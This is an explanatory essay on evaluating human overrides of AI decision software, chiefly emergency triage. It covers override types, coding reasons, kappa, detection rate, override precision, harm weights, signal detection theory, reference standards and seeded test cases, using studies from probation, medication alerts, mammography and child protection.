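Lowering a forecast helped, while raising one did harm. Part of that contrast comes from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales, which limits the error to 100% when a forecast is too low but sets no limit when it is too high. The manufacturers' median error fell a little after increases, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad increases caused much of the harm. But staff also got the direction wrong more often when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them (34% against 28% at the manufacturers, 51% against 21% at the retailer), and the choice of error measure doesn't affect those figures. *Effective forecasting and judgmental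 adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version, attributes the pattern to optimism.

Larger increases were also more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they had the direction right 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%. Fildes and colleagues interpret large adjustments as a sign that staff trusted their information. If triage works the same way, a move from level 4 to level 2 is more likely to rest on reliable information than a move from 4 to 3. I would not assume that it does, because nurses have no sales targets, but a hospital can check this on its own cases.

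A small change may also mean only that the score was near a cut-off. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, examined 15,744 people serving sentences in Quebec between 2008 and 2011. Staff overrode the risk category in 4.1% of cases, and 90.3% of those overrides moved the person to the next category up or down. People whose category staff raised were on average 3.2 points short of the higher one, compared with 6.1 points for people whose category staff lowered. When someone scores just below a cut-off, a slight disagreement is enough to move them into the higher category. If triage software calculates a score before it assigns a level, the log should keep the score.

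### Policy or personal choice

Suppose a hospital requires at least level 2 for any feverish baby under four weeks old. A nurse who raises such a baby from level 3 to level 2 is applying the rule, so an evaluator can learn nothing about her judgement from the override. The hospital could build the same rule into the software. A nurse who raises a feverish adult because he seems confused is using her own judgement. Gaube and colleagues make much the same distinction between interventions that a policy fixes in advance and those that overseers work out at the time.

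The American probation study shows how different the two types of override can be. About half were "policy" overrides, which applied to certain groups, mainly people with a history of sex offences. The rest were discretionary, and officers had to justify them in writing. Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and adjusted risk levels predicted a new arrest within two years, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

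| Type of override | Share of all cases | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offences | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 5.1% | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The steepest loss was almost inevitable, because officers put 93% of the people in the sex-offence group into the highest level, leaving little difference in level by which to tell them apart. The discretionary overrides did less damage, but they did not pick out riskier people either. Police arrested 7.6% of those who ended up in the second-lowest level after a discretionary override, nearly all of whom officers had raised from the lowest. They arrested 20.6% of the people with discretionary overrides whom the PCRA had placed in the second-lowest level.

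One objection is that closer supervision may have prevented some arrests. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was the same under the original and the adjusted levels, but this doesn't answer the objection. Both sets of levels describe the same people and the same arrests, so the overall rate had to be identical whether or not supervision helped. The objection applies equally to triage, where raising a patient's priority can prevent the collapse that would have shown that the nurse was right.

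Still, the finding extends beyond one agency. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools. Where researchers analysed the overridden cases separately, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. Most of this literature concerns overrides that raise the risk level. In Ontario, according to *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, staff overrode 15.4% of cases and raised the risk level in 94.1% of those. But Cohen and colleagues also cite a Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018) in which staff lowered the risk level for 144 people and raised it for 93, and the AUC again fell among the overridden cases.

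The two sources can be hard to separate. The federal policy named the groups, but officers still decided whether to override each person, so a "policy" override here was permitted, not required. A hospital should record each override as required, permitted or chosen.

### One case or many

Most overrides affect one patient, but some human decisions affect many. In flu season, a charge nurse might change a threshold by telling her staff to treat every level 3 patient with low blood oxygen as level 2. After a faulty update, the head of the department might suspend the software. Gaube and colleagues give a similar example from radiology, in which a radiologist overrides one output, a governance committee restricts the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

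Decisions that apply to many patients at once distort the override count. If a charge nurse's instruction changes the triage level of 40 patients, the log records 40 overrides, although only one person made a judgement. If an engineer changes the software's threshold instead, the outputs change, the nurses agree with them, and the log records no overrides. Suspending the software removes both the outputs and the overrides. A hospital therefore needs to keep a separate, dated list of threshold changes and suspensions, and to mark each override that followed from one of them.

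### Five grounds and what each one implies

| Ground | Triage example | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Information the AI lacked | The nurse sees that the woman with the aching jaw is grey and sweating | Add the information as an input, or keep relying on the nurse for it |
| Wrong input data | Someone typed a pulse of 58 instead of 158 | Fix the data entry or the device, and leave the model alone |
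| A different estimate of risk | Nurse and software both know that a feverish man is having chemotherapy, and only the nurse thinks it urgent | Check outcomes in similar cases, then correct the model or train the staff |
| An ethical objection | A girl with a minor injury would have to wait beside the man she says hit her | Decide on a rule, since better prediction will not settle it |
| A shortage of beds or staff | The nurse agrees that a man is level 2 but enters level 3 because no bed is free | Add capacity, and record urgency separately from what the department can offer |

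Mixing up these types can lead engineers to retrain a model on the wrong overrides. If they use overrides that nurses made because the beds were full, the model may start to rate patients who arrive on busy evenings as less ill. Retraining it on cases with mistyped pulses would be nearly as bad, since the model's output was correct for the numbers it received.

There is some evidence for the first ground in triage itself. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* covers Dutch patients with symptoms of a stroke or of its short-lived form. The decision tool's accuracy was poor to moderate, and overrides by nurses appeared to improve safety without reducing efficiency. The researchers infer that nurses or their supervising doctors pick up something that the tool does not yet include. That seems likely, but the results would also have improved if nurses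 had simply weighed the same facts better than the tool did.

The English telephone study suggests that the third ground can depend heavily on the clinician. The individual clinician was by far the strongest predictor of an urgent result. Even excluding the most extreme 5% of clinicians, the odds of an urgent result differed by a factor of 55 between the two ends of the range. With variation that large, many disagreements about risk will reflect who is on duty, and a hospital that adjusted its model to match them would be fitting it to whoever happened to be working.

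The stated reason for an override often suggests the wrong ground. In the probation study, the most common justification for discretionary overrides was substance abuse, at 25.1%. The PCRA already scores substance abuse, as it does some of the other common justifications, so the officers were giving extra weight to a fact the tool had counted. These overrides therefore reflect a different estimate of risk, although the stated reason sounds like information the tool lacked.

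A short series of questions, asked in a fixed order, settles many of the borderline cases:

1. Was an input wrong, or blank when it should have been filled in? If so, code wrong input data.
2. Did the nurse rely on a fact for which the software has no field? If so, code missing information.
3. Would she have chosen the AI's level with free beds and a full staff? If so, code a shortage.
4. Does she accept the estimate of risk but object to ranking the patient that way? If so, code an ethical objection.
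5. If none of these applies, code a different estimate of risk.

The order is partly arbitrary, and an override can have two reasons. For example, a nurse may think a patient is slightly less urgent than the software rated them, but override the rating only because the department is full. Coders should record the main reason and any second one. They should not judge whether an ethical objection was sound, because that depends on the hospital's stated rules.

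### Coding the grounds

Coders need written definitions, with one example that fits each ground for overriding and one that almost fits. Two people then code the same overrides without seeing each other's answers. They should not know what happened to the patient, because a nurse's reason looks more insightful when the coder knows that the patient had, for example, a heart attack. A third person settles disagreements.

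*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a version of this procedure for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. A researcher extracted relevant information on 300 overridden alerts, an attending physician reviewed each case, and a third reviewer joined the discussion when the two disagreed. They coded whether each override was appropriate rather than the reason for it, but the same steps could be used to code reasons. The reviewers did not know how often individual prescribers overrode alerts, which is a sensible precaution. If the physician worked from the researcher's extracts, though, any mistake in them would have affected both people's judgments.

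Raw agreement flatters coders, because two people who assigned grounds at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 overrides and choose the same ground for 78. To find the agreement expected by chance, we multiply the shares of overrides that the two coders assigned to each ground, then add the products.

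| Ground | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the AI lacked | 50% | 45% | 22.5% |
| Wrong input data | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Different estimate of risk | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Ethical objection | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Shortage | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 32.25% |

Kappa is (0.78 − 0.3225) ÷ (1 − 0.3225), or about 0.68, so the coders achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. They should calculate kappa before they discuss their disagreements, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

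An overall kappa can hide poor agreement in one category. In *The effectiveness of the South African Triage Toll use*, a study at a hospital in Botswana, nurses and an expert panel assigned the same triage level in 64% of cases, with a kappa of 0.4. Kappa was 0.6 for routine patients but only 0.2 for very urgent ones. Similarly, people classifying the reasons for overrides could agree easily about mistyped numbers but hardly at all about ethical objections, which are also likely to be rare.

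Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. If both coders put 95% of overrides under "shortage" and agree on 92 cases out of 100, kappa is only about 0.16, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. The raw agreement, kappa and counts are best reported together.

Adding categories also leaves fewer overrides in each. Two directions, two sizes, three sources, three kinds of reach and five grounds make 180 combinations, and at a desk with 48 overrides a week, most of them would stay empty for months. An evaluator can instead sort overrides by direction and ground together, and use the other features only for particular questions.

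### Medication alerts and the trouble with menus

Hospitals have been recording reasons for overrides longest with medication alerts, which warn doctors when a drug they prescribe may be unsafe for the patient. The doctor can override the alert and usually has to pick a reason from a menu. Many of these systems follow fixed rules and warn far too often, so their override rates are a poor guide to what nurses would do with triage software. The alerts are more useful for showing what can be learned by sorting overrides into types instead of only counting them.

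*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to early 2019. Across the studies, override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one study, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones, a difference that the override rates alone would not have shown.

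Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97, but the studies aren't directly comparable because each research team wrote its own criteria. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of that gap must come from real differences between hospitals and alerts, but some may come from the criteria. High agreement doesn't rule this out, since two reviewers who apply the same overly strict rule will also agree almost perfectly.

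Newer studies do not show overrides becoming rarer. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. Overriding is probably the right response to many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, which used alerts from 2019 and 2020, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of clinically relevant alerts could be much higher overall.

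The recorded reasons are less informative than their number suggests. For 37.7% of the alerts in the Saudi study, nobody chose or wrote down a reason. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings in primary care, 158 of which reviewers judged inappropriate. The most common reason, at 43.9%, was "will monitor as recommended". Doctors chose "other" 98 times and gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases.

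When a doctor overrides an alert and selects "will monitor", she records what she plans to do next but not why she disagreed. She may have known something about the patient, thought the risk was small, or just wanted to close the box. She picks a reason from the menu after she has already decided, when the quickest acceptable answer lets her get on with her work. The menu may also omit the true reason, or word it in a way that nobody wants next to their name. A triage nurse who lowered a patient's priority because no bed was free has good cause to pick "clinical judgement" instead of "department full", particularly if managers read the log.

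A hospital can partly test whether the reasons staff choose from the override menu are accurate. If a doctor chose "will monitor", the patient's record should show whether anyone did. The hospital can also shuffle the order of the menu at random. If staff choose a reason more often when it is listed first, some of them are clicking without reading. For a sample of overrides, someone other than the nurse's manager can ask her on the same shift what she saw and what she would have done if the department had been empty. She may still tidy up her account, but coders can compare it with the reason she chose. If the two often differ, the hospital should not use the menu reasons to decide what to repair.

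## Checking whether overrides were right

A nurse can have a sensible reason for an override and still be wrong. To judge the override itself, an evaluator needs a reference standard for the triage level the patient should have had. Comparing the AI's output with that level puts each case into one of four cells.

| | Nurse overrides | Nurse accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI output wrong | Justified override | Missed error |
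| AI output right | Needless override | Correct acceptance |

The cells give the detection rate and a second measure, override precision, which is the share of overrides that are justified.

detection rate = justified overrides ÷ (justified overrides + missed errors)

override precision = justified overrides ÷ (justified overrides + needless overrides)

An override is justified if the AI's output was wrong, even if the nurse's level is also wrong. Suppose the software puts the woman with the aching jaw at level 4 and she needs level 2. A nurse who moves her to level 3 still leaves her under-triaged, and one who moves her to level 5 makes the error worse, yet both overrides are justified. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) define effective oversight in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* as detecting inaccurate or inadequate outputs and then intervening appropriately, and both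 nurses fail at the intervention. For each justified override, the evaluator should therefore record whether the final level was right, closer to right than the AI's level, or further away.

### Two departments with equally good software

Suppose two emergency departments each triage 10,000 patients with software that is wrong in 1,000 cases.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 500 | 450 |
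| of which corrected | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 500 | 550 |
| Right outputs overridden | 700 | 150 |
| Right outputs accepted | 8,300 | 8,850 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 45% |
| Override precision | 42% | 75% |
| Wrong final decisions | 1,300 | 750 |

Nurses in both departments correct 400 of the software's errors, but Department A's nurses also make 700 correct outputs wrong, compared with 150 in Department B. Overrides therefore add a net 300 errors in A and remove a net 250 in B, even though A has the higher detection rate. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only when they correct more outputs than they make wrong.

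That rule gives a minimum for override precision. If nurses choose the right level in 80% of justified overrides, as in A, precision has to exceed about 56% before overriding reduces errors. If they always chose the right level, the minimum would be 50%. Nurses who overrode at random would have a precision of 10%, because 10% of the outputs are wrong. Even A's nurses are far better than that at finding errors, but they aren't good enough to override as often as they do, at least if all errors count equally.

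Precision takes less work to measure than the detection rate, because an evaluator has to review only the overrides. Measuring the detection rate also requires finding the errors that nurses accepted, which are scattered among thousands of ordinary cases. Evaluators usually estimate the number of these errors by reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs. In department B, a panel could assess all 600 overrides and one in twenty of the 9,400 accepted outputs. It would expect to find about 27 errors among those 470 cases, but by chance it could easily find as few as 18 or as many as 37. After multiplying by 20 to estimate the total number of accepted errors, the panel could put the detection rate anywhere from about 38% to 56%. Reviewing one accepted output in five would narrow the range to about 41% to 49%.

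A hospital that reviews only overrides will never learn its detection rate, however carefully it reviews them.

### When some errors do more harm than others

Counting all errors equally gives the same weight to leaving a heart attack patient in the waiting room (under-triage) as to giving a bed to someone with a sprained wrist (over-triage). Suppose that 600 of the software's 1,000 errors in department A were under-triage and 400 were over-triage, and that a case of under-triage does five times as much harm as a case of over-triage.

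| | Under-triage | Over-triage | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| After overrides | 200 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 2,100 |

This pattern would arise if nurses rescued 400 under-triaged patients and needlessly raised the priority of 700 others. Errors rise by 30%, yet weighted harm falls by 38%. To find the weight at which the overrides neither help nor hurt, we set the two totals equal:

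600w + 400 = 200w + 1,100

The solution is w = 1.75. Anyone who thinks under-triage is more than 1.75 times as harmful as over-triage should prefer A with its overrides to A without them. People who disagree about whether the right weight is three or ten can still agree that A is better with its overrides, so the break-even weight is often more useful than a harm score calculated at a single weight.

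B's advantage over A also becomes uncertain. At a weight of five, B's total harm is lower than A's only if at most 337 of its 750 remaining errors are under-triage.

Weighted harm doesn't distinguish between a patient who needed level 2 and got level 3 and one who needed level 2 and got level 5, unless the weights depend on the size of the error as well as its direction. It also adds the same amount of harm for each case of over-triage, though the seven-hundredth unnecessary level 2 in a crowded department probably delays more people than the first.

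Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used a published set of outcome tiers to calculate a harm index for 226 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. An error scored 5 if a patient whose illness turned out to be life-threatening had gone to the non-urgent queue, 2 if a patient who turned out to need substantial treatment or admission had gone there, and 1 if a patient who needed neither had been rated urgent or higher. They compared the original nurse triage with two versions of a language model, one of which looked up the local triage guideline and similar past cases before answering. Neither version advised the nurses, so the study contains no overrides, but the index would work the same way for final decisions after overrides.

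| | Life-threatening, rated non-urgent | Needed treatment or admission, rated non-urgent | Needed neither, rated urgent or higher | Harm per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0 | 13 | 18 | 19.47 |
| Model without look-up | 0 | 8 | 30 | 20.35 |
| Model with look-up | 0 | 6 | 19 | 13.72 |

Neither the nurses nor the models sent a patient with a life-threatening illness to the non-urgent queue, so the weight of 5 did not affect the result. The nurses ranked above the model without look-up at the weight of 2, but would have come last at any weight above 2.4. The model with look-up comes first at any plausible weight. It did less harm than the nurses in 14 cases, more in 8 and the same amount in the other 204, so its lead over them could be due to chance.

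The weight given to each kind of error can decide whether the humans or the AI score better, so a hospital should set its weights before it sees the results. It should also publish the number of errors of each kind so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Separating skill from willingness

A nurse can raise her detection rate by overriding more often, without getting better at spotting errors. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for tasks such as picking out a faint blip on a radar screen, measures separately how well someone tells signal from noise and how readily they report a signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. They call the ability to detect errors "sensitivity" and the tendency to report an error, given how strong the evidence seems, "response bias".

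The theory pictures the nurse as having, for each output, some degree of suspicion that it is wrong. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two overlap. She overrides when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her skill is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(share of right outputs overridden)

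Here z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% (z = 0) | 45% (z = −0.13) |
| Right outputs overridden | 7.8% (z = −1.42) | 1.7% (z = −2.13) |
| d′ | 1.4 | 2.0 |

B's nurses are better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, although they catch slightly fewer of the wrong ones. They are also more reluctant to override.

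The distinction matters when a manager decides what to change. Suppose A's manager sees the 700 needless overrides and tells the nurses to override as sparingly as B's do. If their skill stays the same and they override only 1.7% of right outputs, they will catch only about 24% of the errors. If B's nurses overrode as many right outputs as A's do now, they would catch about 72%. For A to match B's results, the hospital has to improve the skill of A's nurses, perhaps by giving them more time with the patient or showing them which inputs the software used. Langer and colleagues discuss features of the task, the system and the person that may affect sensitivity or response bias.

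How readily nurses should override the software depends on the harm weights. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a nurse should override only when she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If under-triage is five times as bad as over-triage, she should raise a patient's priority when the chance that the software has under-triaged him exceeds one in six, assuming she would move him to the right level. Many of her overrides will then be needless, so her precision may be well below 50% even though she is doing what the hospital wants.

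Triage does not fully meet the assumptions behind d′. The simple version assumes that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. It also assumes a choice between two actions, but a nurse chooses among several triage levels. Nurses may notice under-triage well but over-triage poorly, in which case separate figures are better than a combined one. d′ is also infinite for a nurse who happens to make no needless overrides, so it is a poor way to rank nurses who have seen few cases.

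Langer and colleagues extend the method to unfair outputs and point out that an evaluator first has to choose a standard of fairness. Without one, the evaluator can't calculate what share of unfair outputs an overseer detects.

### Choosing the reference standard

All of these measures require knowing the right triage level. Wong and Wong note that there is no universally accepted gold standard for how urgent a patient's condition is on arrival. Evaluators use a panel of experts, the patient's later outcome, a written guideline, or a combination of these.

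An expert panel judges whether a decision was reasonable given what the nurse could have known. In the Hong Kong study, two emergency nurses with more than ten years' experience each read the notes made at triage, without seeing the original level or what happened later, and a third senior nurse settled their disagreements. The two agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.887. (The weighted version of kappa penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.)

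However, such a panel sees only what somebody wrote down. If a nurse overrides the software because a man looks grey and does not record it, the panel will judge her override needless. This error most affects overrides based on information the AI lacked, which are the main reason to have an overseer. Showing the panel her reason would help, but it would also reveal that she overrode the software. A better solution is to have nurses record a short bedside impression of every patient before the software's level appears, and to give the panel those notes.

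Later outcomes do not depend on anyone's notes, but they can still mislead, partly because the triage decision may itself change the outcome and because outcomes reveal information that was not available at triage. For example, a man with crushing chest pain deserves a high priority even if the cause turns out to be indigestion, but judging by the outcome would count that priority as over-triage.

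The Hong Kong figures show how far the two standards can diverge. The panel put 46 of 236 patients in the two most urgent categories, but only 13 of the 226 with known outcomes had a life-threatening course. The standards also diverged for non-urgent ratings. The panel agreed with every non-urgent rating by the model with look-up, yet 6 of the 83 patients who received that rating and had known outcomes went on to need substantial treatment or admission. If a nurse had raised the priority of one of those six, her override would have been needless by the panel's standard but justified by the outcome.

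A written guideline is the easiest standard to apply, and different evaluators should get nearly the same answers from it. But judging overrides against a guideline treats justified exceptions as errors, and is partly circular when the software uses the same guideline, as the Hong Kong model did. A guideline is therefore best for finding clear breaches, such as a feverish newborn triaged at level 4.

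Many studies use a single physician's judgement in place of a panel. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared triage decisions by nurses and two chatbots with those of physicians for 1,505 children who came to an Istanbul emergency department in March and April 2025. Nurses triaged the children first, using the Emergency Severity Index. A paediatric specialist who did not know which level the nurse had assigned assessed each child within 15 to 30 minutes of arrival, before any test results were available. The chatbots received the child's age, sex, complaint, chronic illnesses and vital signs as text. No child was at level 1, so "critical" here means level 2.

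| | Same level as physician | Critical children recognised | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.1% | 48 of 129 | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 107 of 129 | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 126 of 129 | 36.3% | 16.6% |

Grok 3 found nearly all the critical children, but it did so by rating too many children critical. Only 37.2% of the children it rated critical were critical according to the physicians.

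The nurses did not see the chatbots' answers. If they had seen ChatGPT's levels and always kept their own, they would have made 346 more errors than if they had always accepted ChatGPT's. This count assumes the physicians were right, but Aygun and colleagues did not measure how often two of the several physicians would have given the same child the same level. Some of the nurses' 706 "errors" may be cases on which physicians would also have disagreed. Random disagreement among physicians would lower everyone's score, though, so it does not easily explain why ChatGPT did so much better than the nurses. The nurses recognised 59.5% of the critical children who had a chronic illness and 28.3% of those who did not, a difference the overall figures don't show.

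Even a fairly accurate reference standard can badly distort the detection rate. Suppose the panel in department B recognises every wrong output but also marks 5% of the right ones as wrong. Because there are so many right outputs, that adds 450 false errors to the 1,000 real ones. The nurses have no reason to override these outputs more often than other right ones, so they override only about 8 of them. Their measured detection rate falls from 45% to about 32%, while override precision barely changes. Before calculating a detection rate, an evaluator should have a second panel assess some of the same cases, especially accepted outputs that the first panel called wrong.

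### Warnings that radiologists rejected

Breast cancer screening in Germany provides an unusually large record of specialists overruling an AI, and also shows how a reference standard can be missing where it matters most. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images. For 260,739 women, at least one of the two used viewing software with AI from the company Vara. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

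The software tagged some examinations as normal in advance. It also had a "safety net" for examinations it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist read these without help, and a warning appeared only if she judged the images unsuspicious. She could then reject the warning, or accept it and change her assessment. This design automatically records her first judgement, which a triage log seldom does.

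The safety net triggered for 3,959 examinations, and the software showed a warning in 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 541 women returning for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, an override rate of 52%.

Nobody knows how many of those rejections were right. Women could go on to further tests if their radiologists accepted the warning, but usually had none if the radiologists rejected it. Eisemann and colleagues say the rejections may have spared women unnecessary tests or missed opportunities to find cancers early, and they plan to investigate after two to three years of follow-up.

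In the meantime, we can set rough limits on override precision. If cancer was as common among the rejected warnings as among the accepted ones, the radiologists dismissed about 219 cancers, and override precision was 81%. The true number is probably lower, because they had looked at the marked regions and presumably rejected the less worrying ones. If none of the rejected cases had cancer, every rejection was right, and precision was 100%. Radiologists who rejected warnings at random would also have scored about 81%, so that score would not be evidence of skill.

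Radiologists also flagged examinations that the software had tagged as normal. In the AI group, 8,032 of these went to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss suspicious images. This led to 1,905 recalls for further tests and 20 cancer diagnoses. Not all 8,032 were overrides, because often only one of the two radiologists used the AI software and the other could not see the tag. Still, precision was very low, with about 400 conferences and 95 recalls for each cancer found.

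Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the software had cleared every "normal" examination without a human reading. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI, compared with the 17.6% the study found. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower, compared with 2.5% lower. Radiologists therefore found a few more cancers by overriding "normal" tags, but they also made many more recalls. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the weights given to detected cancers and recalls.

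Follow-up can eventually supply some of the missing outcomes, usually by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These cancers are rare, so a study needs a very large number of patients. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports on a trial of 105,934 women, in which the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. An emergency department can get an answer sooner by tracking patients who return within 72 hours and need admission, or who need intensive care soon after reaching a ward. Wong and Wong recorded both. These events are also rare, and they don't include missed errors that do no lasting damage.

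### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

A malfunction occasionally shows how overseers respond to errors in real work. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool for the staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. It gives each call a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

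The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. As a result, the tool had shown some workers the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen.

Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, and around 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest they chose well. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

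The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Workers overrode the tool, closing the call without an investigation, for 34% of all flagged calls and 43% of those flagged by mistake. If nearly all the flags were correct, d′ is only about 0.25, which would mean that workers could barely tell a wrong flag from a right one. That may be unfair to them, because the flag predicts long-term risk and a worker can have good reasons to close a call that the tool flagged correctly.

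There were also only 41 wrong flags, according to Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), who reanalyzed the data with regression models in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. With so few cases, the 57% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so its difference from 66% could easily be chance.

Fogliato and colleagues are also more cautious in the later paper about what the flags did. They compared wrongly flagged calls with similar unflagged calls. Workers seemed to investigate the flagged calls more often, although the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Those investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. The researchers take this as a hint of automation bias. It is compatible with the earlier finding because the two papers make different comparisons. Workers may resist a wrong flag slightly more than a right one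 and still investigate more than they would with no flag. A detection rate alone cannot show this second effect, which is a good reason to record first judgements.

For scores that were too low, the 2022 paper supports the earlier result. Workers' odds of sending these calls for investigation were about 1.7 times those for calls with correct scores and the same recalculated risk. But the malfunction did not affect calls at random, and the affected families may have been at higher risk in ways that any attentive worker would have noticed from the call. Researchers also learn whether a family needed services only if a worker sent the call for investigation, so they cannot see the errors that workers accepted by closing a call, just as they cannot see the cancers missed when warnings were rejected.

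Workers in Allegheny County also had advantages that a triage nurse may lack. They could hear the caller and open the records, which still held the correct information, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who had only ever worked with the score would do as well, which their data cannot show. Attention to a score may also depend on where it falls. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that staff disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. Errors in extreme scores might therefore do much more damage than errors in the middle.

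### Seeded cases

A hospital can test its nurses with seeded cases without waiting for a malfunction. The evaluator knows the right triage level for each case in advance, so nobody has to search thousands of accepted outputs for mistakes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to run a trial with wrong scores on real allegations of abuse, and the same objection applies to giving a nurse a false triage level for a real patient. Seeded cases for triage therefore have to come from past records or actors. A workable version might go like this:

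1. A panel chooses past cases in which it is confident of the right level, including some that the software got wrong and some that it got right.
2. Nurses work through them in a copy of the triage screen, at the usual pace and among other past cases, without knowing which ones are tests.
3. The evaluator calculates the detection rate from the wrong outputs and the share of needless overrides from the right ones.
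4. Afterwards, the evaluator shows each nurse the errors she missed.

The test needs to include correct AI outputs as well as seeded errors, because a nurse who overrode everything would get a perfect score on errors alone. It also needs enough seeded errors. If nurses catch 45% of 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction, and more if the same few nurses make most of the decisions.

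Errors that the software has actually made, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them, make a better test than invented ones. An evaluator who invents errors will tend to produce obvious ones, such as an unconscious man assigned to level 5, and nurses will catch nearly all of them. But even the real errors available are only those that someone has already discovered, which are probably easier to spot than the rest.

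Nurses may also be more alert in a test. If one case in five contains an error, they will soon expect errors, whereas on an ordinary shift they might see one in fifty. The evaluator can keep seeded errors rare, but then needs many more cases. Paper cases also leave out the patient, so a nurse cannot see that someone is grey and sweating unless the notes mention it, and if they do, she no longer has to notice it herself. Seeded cases can therefore overstate detection because nurses are paying more attention, or understate it because they have less information, and the evaluator may not know which effect is larger.

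Reviewers' strategies also affect how many seeded errors they catch. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades. Even a skilled reviewer who checks only borderline cases will miss a seeded error in a case that looks clear. The evaluator should therefore spread the seeded errors across easy and difficult cases and report the detection rate for each.

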